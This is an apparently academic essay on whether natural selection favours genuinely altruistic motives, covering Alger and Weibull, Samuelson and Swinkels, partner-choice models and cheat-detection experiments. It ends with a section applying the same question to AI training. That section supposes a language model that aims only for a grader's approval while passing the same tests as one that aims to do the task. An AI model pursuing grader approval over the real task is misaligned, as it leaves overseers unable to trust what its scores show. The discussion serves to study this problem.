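Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, found another way for unselfish preferences to survive, even when nobody can see other people's preferences. They dropped the assumption that people meet at random. Relatives, neighbours and former schoolmates often share values because they got them from the same source, so people with an unusual preference meet each other more often than they would by chance. The index of assortativity, σ, measures this tendency. For a very rare type, it is the probability that one carrier's partner is another carrier. It is 0 under random meeting and 1/2 between full siblings who inherit their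 preferences from their parents.

Alger and Weibull let almost any preference compete. The one that stood out belongs to a type they call *homo moralis*, who cares partly about their own payoff and partly about the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. Alger and Weibull compare this second concern to Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could will everyone to follow.

A simple donation game shows how this works. Each of two people can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. If one person helps with probability *x* and the partner helps with probability *y*, the first person's payoff is

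*by* − *cx*.

Someone who gives weight *k* to "what if everyone did this?" replaces *y* with *x* in that part of the calculation, and so maximises

(1 − *k*)(*by* − *cx*) + *k*(*bx* − *cx*) = (1 − *k*)*by* + (*kb* − *c*)*x*.

Only the last term depends on the person's own choice, so this person helps when *kb* > *c*.

An ordinary altruist adds the partner's payoff, with some weight *r*, to their own:

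(*by* − *cx*) + *r*(*bx* − *cy*) = (*b* − *rc*)*y* + (*rb* − *c*)*x*.

The altruist helps when *rb* > *c*, where *r* measures how much the altruist cares, not how closely the two are related. If *b* is 3, *c* is 1 and both weights are one half, then *kb* and *rb* are both 1.5. Both people help, so we can't tell from their behavior in this game which motive each has.

If nobody in a population helps, everyone gets 0. When a rare type of helper appears, each helper meets another helper with probability σ and gets *b* − *c*, and otherwise loses *c*. Its average payoff is σ*b* − *c*, so helping spreads when σ*b* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule with σ in place of relatedness. Between siblings, with σ = 0.5, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the average is 0.5, so helpers do better than the selfish majority.

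The result depends on how people acquire their values. Suppose each sibling copies a parent's preferences 80% of the time and otherwise copies a random adult. Alger and Weibull's formula then gives a σ of 0.8²/2, or 0.32. Multiplying this by the benefit of 3 gives 0.96, which is less than the cost of 1, so helping would no longer spread.

Their general theorem is that *homo moralis* with *k* equal to σ resists invasion by any type that behaves differently. A purely selfish type can't survive if σ is above 0 and selfishness makes it behave differently from this *homo moralis*. They add that people might have a separate weight for each part of life, and so be generous at home, where σ is high, and selfish in a market, where it is low.

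However, the theorem identifies a way of behaving more than a way of thinking. In the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a person helps if they put a weight above one third on either the Kantian question or the partner's payoff. Alger and Weibull also show that selection would favour the same behaviours if people inherited fixed behaviours instead of preferences, at least when *homo moralis* always has a single best choice.

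### What the formulas leave out

Economists use a utility function to describe choices, and two people with very different ultimate desires can have the same one. This is the main lesson for the debate over egoism in Clavien and Chapuisat's *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism* (2015). They suggest, for example, that *k* could stand for a belief. Suppose a selfish woman thinks there is a probability *k* that her partner will do whatever she does. Her expected payoff is then given by exactly the formula for *homo moralis*. She helps when *kb* > *c*, even though she wants only her own benefit.

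A hedonist fits the model just as easily. Someone who gets a glow worth 1.5 units from helping will help even if they lose 1 unit by doing so. Clavien and Chapuisat list other mechanisms that could underlie *homo moralis*, including a calculation that cooperation benefits oneself, a tendency to trust people who share one's norms, and a genuine desire to follow the golden rule. Alger and Weibull say in a footnote that their theory does not address such proximate causes.

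Moralists and altruists do sometimes act differently. Suppose two people can move a log only by lifting together. Lifting costs each of them 1, and each gains 3 if the log moves. One of them is sure that the other won't lift. An altruist won't lift either, because lifting alone helps nobody. But someone who gives half the weight to the actual outcome and half to "what if everyone did this?" scores lifting at ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2, or 0.5, and not lifting at 0, and so lifts. That person is following a principle, which isn't the same as caring about the other person. Clavien and Chapuisat therefore don't count concern for the golden rule or the common good as psychological altruism.

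Alger and Weibull's theorem would count against psychological altruism if selection favored moralists over altruists, but Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) argue in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* that it doesn't. Alger and Weibull test whether a type is stable by comparing its payoff with an invader's in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which each type is doing the best it can by its own standards. Some games have no equilibrium under their definitions, so there are no payoffs to compare and *homo moralis* passes the test automatically.

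Akdeniz and colleagues closed this loophole by letting people choose at random between actions, or take different roles. There are two ways to make each change. In the first, moralists and altruists sometimes behave differently, but when they do, altruists can invade moralists and moralists can't invade altruists. In the second, moralists are safe from invasion, but anything they do in equilibrium is also an equilibrium for altruists, so the difference in behaviour almost disappears.

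This favors altruists over moralists but not over hedonists. A hedonist whose pleasure rose by half of any gain to the partner would make the same choices as an altruist who gave that gain a weight of one half. Clavien and Chapuisat say that few mechanisms besides empathic feelings or a real desire to help are likely to make someone weigh a partner's welfare in every kind of interaction. That seems plausible, but empathic feelings could motivate a hedonist too.

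Clavien and Chapuisat still conclude that people can be psychologically altruistic, and that this altruism evolved mainly towards those who raised the altruist's own reproductive success, such as children, romantic partners and long-term cooperators. The models help identify whom we should expect people to treat well, but they don't show that parents want their children's welfare for its own sake. Clavien and Chapuisat rely on Sober and Wilson's argument from reliability to support that claim.

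*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* examines why individuals should have preferences when a fixed habit could produce the same behaviour. In a single game, following a simple rule such as "always help" takes less effort than working out what one's preferences recommend, so selection favours the rule. Across many different games, an individual would need a separate rule for each. If storing all those rules is burdensome enough, it is better to have one concern for others and work out what it requires in each case. This is close to Schulz's argument about desires and reflexes. It gives a reason to expect goals instead of habits, but the goal could still be either the other's welfare or a pleasure that depends on it.

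### Why value anything except descendants?

Even a parent whom nobody observes, and who never meets anyone with similar values, might leave more descendants by wanting something else. The explanation given earlier for why we don't simply desire fitness was that people are bad at judging what will increase it. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) turned this idea into a model in *Information, evolution and utility*.

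In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an animal either accepts or rejects an option, such as eating some food. Each choice gives it some chance of surviving to reproduce, and it has imperfect information about both chances. Selection can make the animal value both survival and the act of eating. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that if the animal interprets its information correctly, selection should make it value only survival. But if it misjudges the chances, selection will generally favor also giving eating itself some positive or negative value.

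In one of their examples, the animal knows exactly how likely it is to survive if it eats. This chance varies between occasions and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it doesn't eat, its chance is always one third, but its impression of that chance is a random number between 0 and 1. An animal that cares only about survival, and trusts its impressions, survives 50% of the time. The best correction is a liking for food worth one third as much as survival, which raises the figure to about 52.5%. An animal that knew the true chances would survive 55.6% of the time without any liking for food.

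Selection has to correct only for the part of eating's benefit that the animal doesn't understand, and only in close decisions, where a small change in the value it places on eating changes what it does. The best value is therefore not the average benefit of eating. Samuelson and Swinkels say that an animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it doesn't need to value courtship for its own sake.

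The same reasoning limits how much their model supports Sober and Wilson's argument. Suppose that a mother wants to avoid pain and correctly predicts how bad she will feel if she neglects her child, and that selection has already given those feelings the right strength. She would then need no separate desire for the child's welfare. Selection could favor such a desire if she often misjudged her future feelings, as Sober and Wilson think a hedonist would. So the model makes their argument more exact, but the argument still depends on how well parents predict their own feelings.

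Samuelson and Swinkels also cite the economist Arthur Robson, who gave another reason for intermediate goals. Animals have to learn which foods are good for them, and an animal that learned only from the number of its descendants would have very little to learn from. A woman might have six children in her life, but she eats thousands of meals, and if she values certain nutrients, she learns something from every meal.

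Their model also explains why temptation is stronger when its object is in front of us. People may judge fairly well whether a hunting trip is too dangerous, but poorly whether it is safe to leave a steak uneaten, since a famine could come after many good years. Selection can compensate by making an uneaten steak unpleasant to look at. The diner then eats what is available, while the decision to hunt still depends mostly on the dangers.

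Something similar might be true of a child in need. If parents are poor judges of when they can safely ignore a crying child, selection might have made it especially unpleasant to ignore one within sight or hearing. Samuelson and Swinkels don't discuss this case, which would fit hedonism very well. In their equations, though, the value of an action could be either a desire for it or an enjoyment of it. The equations imply that selection should push parents towards care, but not whether it does so through desire or enjoyment.

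### Happiness as selection's incentive

In the model that Luis Rayo and Gary Becker present in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), pleasure is the only motive. They compare selection to an employer who can't tell a worker exactly what to do but can pay for results. The worker knows more about local conditions, such as which trees have fruit. Happiness is the reward, and it comes from things that helped our ancestors reproduce. An earlier draft of the paper lists wealth, health, sex, and the well-being of friends and kin.

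They assume that the brain can produce only a limited range of happiness, and that people can't distinguish two options whose expected happiness is nearly the same. Selection therefore favors using the range in a way that helps people tell better options from worse ones. Suppose that happiness rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the amount of fruit someone gathers goes from 0 to 100. One path yields 50 on average and another yields 52, so their expected happiness differs by only 0.02. Someone who can't detect differences below 0.05 will choose between them at random.

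Now suppose that happiness is 0 below a haul of 51 and 1 above it, and that luck typically moves the haul up or down by about 2. The better path then gives a 69% chance of happiness and the worse path 31%, which is an easy difference to notice. Rayo and Becker prove that, given their assumptions, the best happiness function always has this shape, with a single jump at a benchmark.

The benchmark has to move when conditions change. If everyone's haul rises to 80, a jump at 51 no longer helps anyone choose. So selection should make people compare their results with their own past results and with other people's. This would explain why people get used to good fortune, why they envy their neighbours, and why happiness keeps returning to its usual level.

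A moving benchmark could also keep a hedonistic parent motivated through months of hard care. If a sick baby's parents soon come to expect bad nights, a slightly better night may be enough to make them happy, so they would keep getting some reward from care that once seemed hopeless. This works only if their efforts make some difference. If the baby cries just as much whatever they do, helping won't feel better than staying in bed, whatever the benchmark.

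Rayo and Becker's model assumes hedonism, so it is not evidence that people are hedonists. Its individuals choose whatever brings them the most expected happiness, and selection determines only what makes them happy. To test whether selection favors hedonists, the model would also have to include individuals who want their relatives to do well regardless of their own happiness.

Later work separates the two roles that happiness plays in their model. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) cite psychologists' reports that people routinely choose as if the results will feel better than they do. They argue that selection might favour this gap, because it is adaptive for feelings to adjust to experience, but not for the prospect of that adjustment to distort people's choices. A parent might therefore go on acting as if caring will be rewarding, long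 after experience has shown that it isn't. Either the hedonist's unrevisable belief, which Stich proposed, or a desire that no longer has anything to do with expected pleasure would produce this gap.

### Simulated creatures that learn

These models assume that individuals can work out what best serves their goals. Computer scientists have studied a more realistic case, in which creatures inherit a goal but have to learn how to achieve it.

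In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures in a small world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated how good the creature's situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose its actions and learned from those ratings. Ackley and Littman did not specify what the creatures should value, but those that valued the wrong things tended to die before reproducing. Populations that could both learn and evolve tended to last longest.

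Ackley and Littman also noticed that selection on the inherited goals could weaken. Once creatures were born already doing the right thing, they had less need to learn, so bad goals did them little harm. If parental care began as a reflex, as it seems to have done, selection might likewise have had little effect on what parents valued until care started to depend on learning.

In 2010, Satinder Singh and colleagues examined why the best reward to learn from may differ from fitness. Their simulated creature lived in a grid with two boxes and gained fitness only by eating food from them. In some runs, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The researchers tried thousands of reward functions and found that the best ones rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Creatures with these rewards learned to open the boxes long before there was food inside, so they already knew how when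 it appeared. The experiment shows that rewarding an activity with no immediate benefit can increase fitness. It does not show that the creatures enjoyed playing with boxes for its own sake, though an observer might say they did.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues applied the same idea to concern for others. Groups of five learning agents played two games. In Cleanup, agents earned a point for each apple they collected, but apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earned nothing. In Harvest, apples grew back only where other apples remained nearby, so the group ended up with less if agents quickly picked them all. Agents could also fine one another, which took 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the agent receiving it.

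Each agent learned from its own points plus an extra reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from how many points each of the five players had recently earned. Selection shaped that network over many games. It could have made an agent enjoy other agents' success, resent it or ignore it. The researchers compared several arrangements:

| Extra reward | Partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Nothing collected in Cleanup, about 400 points for the group in Harvest |
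| None | Cooperative agents play together | No better |
| Separate for each agent, selected for that agent's points | Random | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Separate for each agent, selected for that agent's points | Cooperative agents play together | Very good in both games |
| Shared by all five, selected for the group's total points | Random | About as good |

Individual selection with random partners produced little cooperation, as Alger and Weibull's theorem implies. Bringing cooperative agents together also produced little unless they had the extra reward. The benefits of cleaning come later and go mostly to others, so an agent that learns only from its own apples has little chance to learn that cleaning is worthwhile. A reward for other agents' success arrives soon enough to learn from. This is a reason for selection to favour a social motive in animals that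 learn, and models whose individuals already know the best strategy leave it out.

In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to evolve to find other agents' success rewarding. In Harvest, the evolved reward network was more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to respond when others took too many apples. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for the points that others *expected* to earn. This generally worked less well and less steadily, probably because agents first had to learn to predict well. Selection again worked better with a goal that was easy to detect than with one closer to what ultimately mattered.

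The researchers' setup made selection's task much easier. They gave every agent perfect information about everyone's points, so selection didn't have to produce a way of noticing how others were doing. In the version with a shared reward, they also scored each reward network by the whole group's success. Wang and colleagues compare this to a cultural norm that spreads because groups that follow it do well, so this version doesn't model selection on an individual mother's genes.

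The Cleanup agents come closer than any of the other creatures to having an evolved concern for others, but it is unclear what they wanted. The extra reward strengthened whatever behaviour came before it, as pleasure does in Garson's reinforcement hedonism. A trained agent might clean because it aims at other agents' success, because it aims at the reward, or out of habit. Each agent received its latest extra reward as an input, so the researchers could have given a trained agent a falsely high reading. If it then stopped cleaning while the others went without apples, that would be some evidence that it was aiming at the reward. If it kept cleaning, it might care about the others' apples, or it might be acting out of habit.

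## Why would selection produce concern for people who are not kin?

If Sober and Wilson's argument succeeds, it shows that selection would make parents care about their own children. But people also nurse sick friends, give blood to patients they will never meet and jump into rivers to save strangers. This wider concern may be a by-product of parental care, or selection may have favoured it separately because people who care about others attract better friends and partners.

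### Care that spills over

Daniel Batson thinks human sympathy spreads beyond a parent's own children, much as a bird's care spreads to cuckoo chicks. In *Altruism in Humans* (2011), he suggests that empathic concern evolved as part of parents' tenderness towards their young. Children need so many kinds of help that a fixed response would not be enough. Instead, we evolved a concern that almost any sign of need can arouse, provided that we value the person's welfare.

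In *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013), the psychologist Stephanie Preston argues that the human urge to rush to someone's aid descends from the response that leads mother rats to carry stray pups back to the nest, and that the two use much the same brain circuits.

If Batson is right, we should feel more for people who seem vulnerable, even if they aren't much like us. If Preston is right, we should act most readily when we know what to do and the victim is helpless, visibly distressed and in immediate danger. A strong swimmer, for example, should feel a powerful urge to dive in after a drowning stranger, but may feel very little about a slow famine abroad.

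In 2005, Batson and his colleagues tested the role of vulnerability in empathy. Students reported more empathy for an injured child, dog or puppy than for an injured student, although the student resembled them most. In 2008, David Lishner and colleagues found that people felt more concern for adults in need who had babyish faces or voices. Preston draws on research with rats, including W. E. Wilsoncroft's 1969 experiment, in which mother rats could press a bar to get pups and kept fetching unrelated pups by the hundred.

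This spillover might have survived selection because a stricter motive would have reduced parents' reproductive success more. Suppose a parent who responded only to their own child would miss one real emergency in 50, because it takes time to work out whose child is screaming. A less selective parent misses none, but makes ten needless runs to other people's children for every emergency involving their own. If a missed emergency means losing the child, and that reduces the parent's reproductive success as much as 1,000 needless runs, the strict parent loses the equivalent of 20 needless runs per emergency on average, while the less selective parent loses only 10.

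Spillover from parental care can't make the motive for helping strangers any more altruistic than the parents' own motive. If parents want their children's welfare for its own sake, the same desire may extend to a stranger's child. But if they help only to end their own distress, someone who rescues a screaming stranger may also be acting only to end the distress of hearing the screams. Spillover also explains concern for the helpless much better than it explains why people are pleased when a healthy friend gets a good job.

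### Choosing a partner who cares

The economist Robert Frank gave a separate argument in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose two people run a shop together, and either could steal from the till without the other finding out. Each would like a partner who won't steal even then, such as someone who sincerely cares about the other person. If people can recognise sincerity, they will choose sincere partners, who may earn more from good partnerships than thieves earn by stealing.

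Suppose two honest partners get 4 each and two thieves get 2 each. If only one partner steals, the thief gets 6 and the victim gets nothing. When nobody can tell the two kinds apart, thieves always average 2 more than honest people, so honest people die out. If everyone can tell them apart at a glance, honest people pair up and get 4 each, while thieves are left to pair with each other and get 2 each.

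Now suppose that telling honest people from thieves takes effort worth 1. An honest person who checks gets 3. One who trusts everybody gets 4 multiplied by the share of honest people, which is more than 3 once that share passes 75%. Honest people therefore stop checking when the share is above 75%, which lets thieves prosper, and check when it is below 75%, so thieves do badly. Frank concluded that selection would leave a mixture of honest people and thieves.

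In 1996 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides pointed out that exchanging favours fails people when they most need help. They compared this to the way banks prefer to lend to people who don't need the money. If a hunter breaks a leg, his friends might have to feed him for two months. Suppose a friend loses 5 units of benefit by doing this, and there is a 10% chance that the hunter will recover well enough to return help worth 20. The expected return is only 2, so a friend who cares only about repayment should leave him.

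This danger was probably common. Sznycer, Delton and colleagues, in *The ecological rationality of helping others*, cite research on the Shiwiar, who hunt and grow crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The research found that 60% of the people sampled would have died if they hadn't belonged to a system of sharing.

Tooby and Cosmides argued that selection favoured making friends who would find us hard to replace. Two people who have hunted together for years may work together better than either could with anybody else. That gives each a reason to keep the other alive, even when the other is unlikely to return the help directly.

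But a person can be hard to replace without being loved for his own sake. A factory owner may go to great lengths to repair an irreplaceable machine that he values only for what it produces. The injured hunter is safest with a friend whose concern doesn't depend on how useful he is likely to be, since a friend who reconsidered that every day might leave when the prospects looked poor. If both friends have this kind of concern, each has some insurance against disaster.

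Sznycer and colleagues ran three experiments on what makes people generous to strangers. Participants could give up money to benefit someone they thought they were dealing with over a computer network, though the researchers were simulating that person. Participants gave up more for strangers in need and for strangers who had been willing to make sacrifices for them. In some cases, they ignored the need and responded only to the willingness to sacrifice.

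Everyone, including cheats, sometimes needs help, so need is a poor guide to who would make a good friend. If sympathy were only parental care extended to strangers, we would expect need to matter even when people knew that the stranger was generous. This result favours partner choice, although people may have both kinds of concern.

### The problem of imitators

If concern attracts partners, people who fake it do even better. In the shop example, a thief who seems honest gets 6. Biologists call this the greenbeard problem, after an imaginary gene that gives its bearers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. A mutant with the beard but not the kindness would soon outbreed the rest.

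Frank's answer is that the emotions that keep us loyal also produce signs that are hard to fake, as embarrassment produces a blush. But Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, note that making the signs harder to fake doesn't solve the problem permanently, because selection will favour any cheat who manages to fake them. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, report another objection, that a person could evolve to be sincerely in love today and still cheat tomorrow.

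Help that requires sacrifice may be a better sign of concern than a sincere face. According to *Cooperating to show that you care*, a signal can stay honest if sending it is worthwhile for sincere people but not for fakes. Suppose nursing you through a fever sets the nurse back 5 units. That is worthwhile for someone to whom your survival is worth 20, but not for a swindler who hopes to gain 4 from your trust. However, the help shows only that the nurse has a stake in your survival, which could be selfish.

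### Can people spot a cheat?

Frank tested his theory with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. They put 99 people into groups of three strangers and let them talk for 30 minutes. Everyone knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. If both players cooperated, they got $2 each, but each could get a dollar more by cheating, whatever the other did. If both cheated, they got $1 each. Before playing, each participant predicted what the other two would do, making 198 predictions in all.

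Players cooperated about 74% of the time. Participants' predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time, and their predictions of cheating were right 57% of the time. Only 26% of all choices were to cheat, so participants learned something from the conversation. But their overall accuracy was about 76%, hardly better than the 74% they would have achieved by always predicting cooperation, and they missed more than half of the cheats.

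Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined them with the original and two earlier replications, for a total of nearly 1,400 predictions. Players showed some ability to predict cooperation in two of the new experiments and none in the third. Across all six experiments, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner was going to cooperate as when the partner was going to cheat. The effect is small. If players expected 60% of cheats to cooperate, they would expect the same of about 77% of cooperators.

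People may need to talk about the right things to detect who will cheat. Manson and colleagues found that people couldn't detect cheats after small talk when nobody had told them that a game would follow. But *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, a 2024 paper, reports that people can predict strangers' cooperation from very little information.

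All these experiments test whether people can predict behaviour, but Frank's argument depends on people recognising the emotions behind it. Those emotions need not include concern for the partner, since a shopkeeper who would feel sick with guilt after stealing is also a good partner, and may blush as easily as an altruist. Frank's argument applies to guilt as well as to love, so the selection he describes can favour a hedonist with a strong conscience. An altruist is a better partner only where guilt might fail, for example when the shopkeeper has a good excuse for stealing.

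### Helping without asking the price

Hoffman and colleagues proposed that people watch whether someone stops to work out what they would give up by helping, which is easier to observe than sincerity. We trust a colleague more if they agree at once to read our paper than if they first ask how long it is.

In the envelope game, two players meet repeatedly. Each round, the first player receives an envelope containing information about how tempting it is to cheat. The temptation is usually low but occasionally high. The first player decides whether to look inside and then whether to cooperate. The second player sees both decisions and either continues or ends the game.

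Suppose the first player gets 1 from cooperating, 2 from cheating when the temptation is low (80% of the time), and 10 from cheating when it is high. If the second player stays, there is an 80% chance of another round, so a partnership in which the first player always cooperates lasts five rounds on average and is worth 5. The table shows what the first player can expect to earn in total.

| First player's strategy | Partner leaves if the first player looks | Partner leaves only after cheating |
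|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Look, then always cooperate | 1 | 5 |
| Look, then cheat when the temptation is high | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Always cheat | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If the partner watches only for cheating, the first player does best by cooperating until the temptation to cheat is large. But suppose the partner gains 1 from each act of cooperation and loses 5 from each betrayal. If the temptation is large in 20% of rounds and the first player cheats only then, the partner averages −0.2 per round (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5), which is worse than having no partnership. If the partner instead leaves as soon as the first player looks at the size of the temptation, the first player does best by never looking, and both players gain.

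In general, if cooperation pays *a* per round and the game continues with probability *w*, the partnership is worth *a*/(1 − *w*). When the partner leaves anyone who looks, cooperation is stable if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ,

where *p* is the chance of a low temptation, and *c*ₗ and *c*ₕ are the gains from cheating when the temptation is low and high. The right-hand side is the average temptation. When the partner allows looking, the partnership must instead be worth at least as much as the largest temptation, *c*ₕ. In the example the partnership is worth 5, the average temptation is 3.6 and the largest is 10, so cooperation is stable only if the first player doesn't look. Refusing to look therefore matters most when large temptations are rare and betrayal does serious harm.

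Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that learned or evolved from thousands of random starting points. Some ended up cooperating without looking, and others always cheating, which is stable whatever the payoffs.

Imitators are a problem for this model too, because a cheat would want to look at the costs while seeming not to. Hoffman and colleagues think this is difficult, at least in some situations, because people who weigh up the costs take longer, ask questions and have wider pupils. But a cheat who already knew the cost would not need to weigh it up, and so might not show these signs.

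### Do people trust those who don't calculate?

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on this idea. In one, participants could choose whether to find out the exact cost of cooperating. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants took to decide. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Other people trusted these uncalculating cooperators more, and the cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

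A later attempt to repeat a central result from Jordan and colleagues failed. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried to repeat one central result from each of 26 online experiments and succeeded with 14. They used 1,826 participants to repeat the Jordan result, compared with 735 in the original. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as a failure. Jordan and colleagues' other results could still be correct, but their paper is now weak support for the theory.

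Hoffman and colleagues also relied on experiments in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly. In the original data from one of these, time pressure raised contributions by 8.6 percentage points, but when many laboratories jointly repeated the experiment, it lowered them by 0.37 points.

Studies of how people judge one another fit the theory better. Hoffman and colleagues describe one in which people thought more highly of someone who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of someone who hesitated first. In another, people took offence when close friends immediately repaid a kindness, but not when strangers did. This is what we would expect if people want friends who don't keep track of favours.

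### Is it concern or a habit?

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that "authentic altruism" is possible, because people who think only of the benefits to others earn enough trust to outweigh the risks. But their model describes choices rather than the desires behind them. People might help without looking at the cost because they care about their partner, or they might do so out of habit or a sense of duty. Experimenters have tried to create such a habit by having people play repeated games in which cooperating benefits them, and then had them play one-shot games in which it doesn't.

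People who care about others sometimes consider how much effort helping will take. A pluralist who wants a friend to do well, and also wants some sleep, has a good reason to ask how long the friend's paper is before agreeing to help with it. Whether someone considers the effort therefore doesn't establish whether they care.

Partner choice does count against a hedonist who calculates. Someone who always does what promises the most pleasure has to compare the temptation with the guilt that would follow from giving in, which means looking at what they could gain. But a hedonist could learn from experience that looking drives friends away, and get into the habit of not looking.

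Cooperation depends on attention as well as motive. Lugrin, Konovalov and Ruff (2025), in *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation*, found that people's choices in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas were related to which outcomes they attended to. They then manipulated participants' attention so they could test its effect separately from how much each person cared about others. Someone who never thinks about the temptation to defect may therefore have been attending to something else.

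Selection for trustworthiness might not favour helpful behaviour. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) presents a model in which people choose whom to trust by seeing who contributes to a joint project. Contributing earns trust because it shows that someone is willing to make a sacrifice. The amount of trust doesn't depend on how much the project benefits others, so a display of loyalty that requires sacrifice but helps nobody could work equally well. Partner choice might therefore have produced loyalty or a sense of duty instead of concern for anyone's welfare.

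Researchers could test whether people help a friend out of concern, out of habit or to seem loyal by letting them choose between helping the friend themselves and secretly arranging for someone more skilled to do it. People who want the friend to do well should arrange the better help, while those who act out of habit or want to seem loyal have less reason to do so.

### Strangers we will never meet again

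Partner choice explains concern for people who might become our partners more easily than it explains generosity to a stranger on a train. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue that such generosity can evolve because people can't be sure that they won't meet again. Suppose helping uses 1 unit of resources and begins an exchange of favours worth 10 units if the two meet again. Helping then brings a net gain on average whenever the chance of another meeting is above 10%, so even someone who is 85% sure they won't meet again should help.

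*Why humans might help strangers* adds that people can't be certain that nobody is watching. If being seen refusing to help is worse for them than helping unseen, selection may have led people to behave most of the time as if they were being watched.

Both explanations leave the motive open. Selection could have given people a vague expectation that they will meet the stranger again, in which case the helper may be self-interested. It could also have given them a concern for whoever is in front of them, which would produce the same help without that expectation. Sznycer and colleagues favour something like the second possibility. They think people often help in order to relieve another's need, and that this motive evolved because acting on it in small ancestral societies often turned strangers into friends.

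### Did natural selection do it, or did culture?

In his 2016 paper, Stich grants for the sake of argument that Batson's experiments prove that psychological altruism exists, and asks whether natural selection explains it. All of Batson's participants were American, and nearly all were college students. Psychologists call people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies WEIRD, and where researchers have good comparisons, WEIRD people are often unusual. Stich suggests that altruism might be like a taste for very spicy food, which is common in some cultures and rare in others.

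Sripada's theory that we evolved to want to follow local norms for their own sake shows how this could happen. Stich imagines a girl called Emma who obeys her community's norms because she believes that God will punish her if she doesn't. As an adult she no longer expects punishment, but she still wants to obey some of the norms. If those norms require helping, she helps partly because of local history, since another community might require help in different circumstances, or not at all.

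Stich presents this only as a possibility. He allows that concern for one's own children may be "hardwired", so his challenge applies mainly to concern for people who aren't kin.

The best reply is that norms can change which inborn motives selection favours. Vlerick (2020), in *Explaining human altruism*, argues that groups with strong norms of cooperation outcompeted others, and that their norms spread culturally. People in these groups rewarded altruists and punished freeloaders. Ordinary natural selection then favoured individuals with altruistic dispositions, because they did better there. Vlerick cites evidence that young children tend to share rewards equally after working together, even when they could keep everything, and that altruistic behaviour occurs in every culture, to varying extents.

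This reply shows that explanations based on culture and natural selection can be compatible, but it doesn't establish that the inborn motive is concern for others. A society that punishes freeloaders also rewards people who fear punishment and people who like following rules. Emma may be one of these people, and if so, she should lose interest in helping if the norm changes. If she has instead learned from the norm to want her neighbours to be well, she should still want this after moving to a place where nobody expects it of her.

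Stich says researchers need to learn more about norms of helping outside WEIRD societies and run suitable versions of Batson's experiments there. Partner choice and spillover would lead us to expect some concern for friends and vulnerable people even in communities with no norm requiring help. If researchers found such communities and people there helped only to gain something for themselves, that would be strong evidence for the cultural explanation.

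### What group selection would add

Group selection would mainly explain how people came to help their group when helping left them with fewer children than their selfish neighbours. Suppose one group has 80 altruists and 20 selfish members, and another has 20 altruists and 80 selfish members. In the first, altruists leave 1.7 children each and selfish people 1.9. In the second, where fewer people help, altruists leave 0.8 and selfish people 1.0. The altruists' share falls within each group, from 80% to 78% and from 20% to 17%, but their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 56% because the first group has many more children. That share can't keep rising unless people regularly form new groups in which altruists are again mostly together, since the selfish share grows within every group.

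Vlerick distinguishes this genetic process from the cultural spread of successful groups' norms, and thinks that only the genetic process faces serious difficulties. In either case, competition between groups can favour people who fight bravely for their tribe, whether they do so out of love, duty or fear of disgrace. Altruistic motives don't depend on group selection. A person who cares about a friend for the friend's own sake may have more surviving children because the friend helps when that person falls ill.

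## What can a selection argument show about the motives of a trained AI system?

People who train AI systems can score what a system does but usually can't see why it does it, which is much like the problem Sober and Wilson face.

Most of these systems are language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, a stage called pretraining, and later use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is usually automatic. It might be a program that tests code the model wrote, or a second model that predicts what people would approve of.

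Suppose a clinic wants a program to schedule its appointments, and a grader runs 20 tests on each program submitted. One model aims to write a program that works for the clinic, another aims for the grader's approval, and a third aims for both. If all three programs pass every test, they get the same score, and training strengthens whatever led each model to write its program. In the same way, if two fathers behaved identically towards a feverish child, selection couldn't favour one over the other, whatever each of them wanted.

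Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, define a motivation as a pattern in a model's workings that favours actions it expects to lead to a certain result. A model can have a motivation in this sense without feeling anything. The paper uses the idea to predict behaviour, and doesn't claim that anything in the network resembles a human desire.

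### How a trait spreads during training

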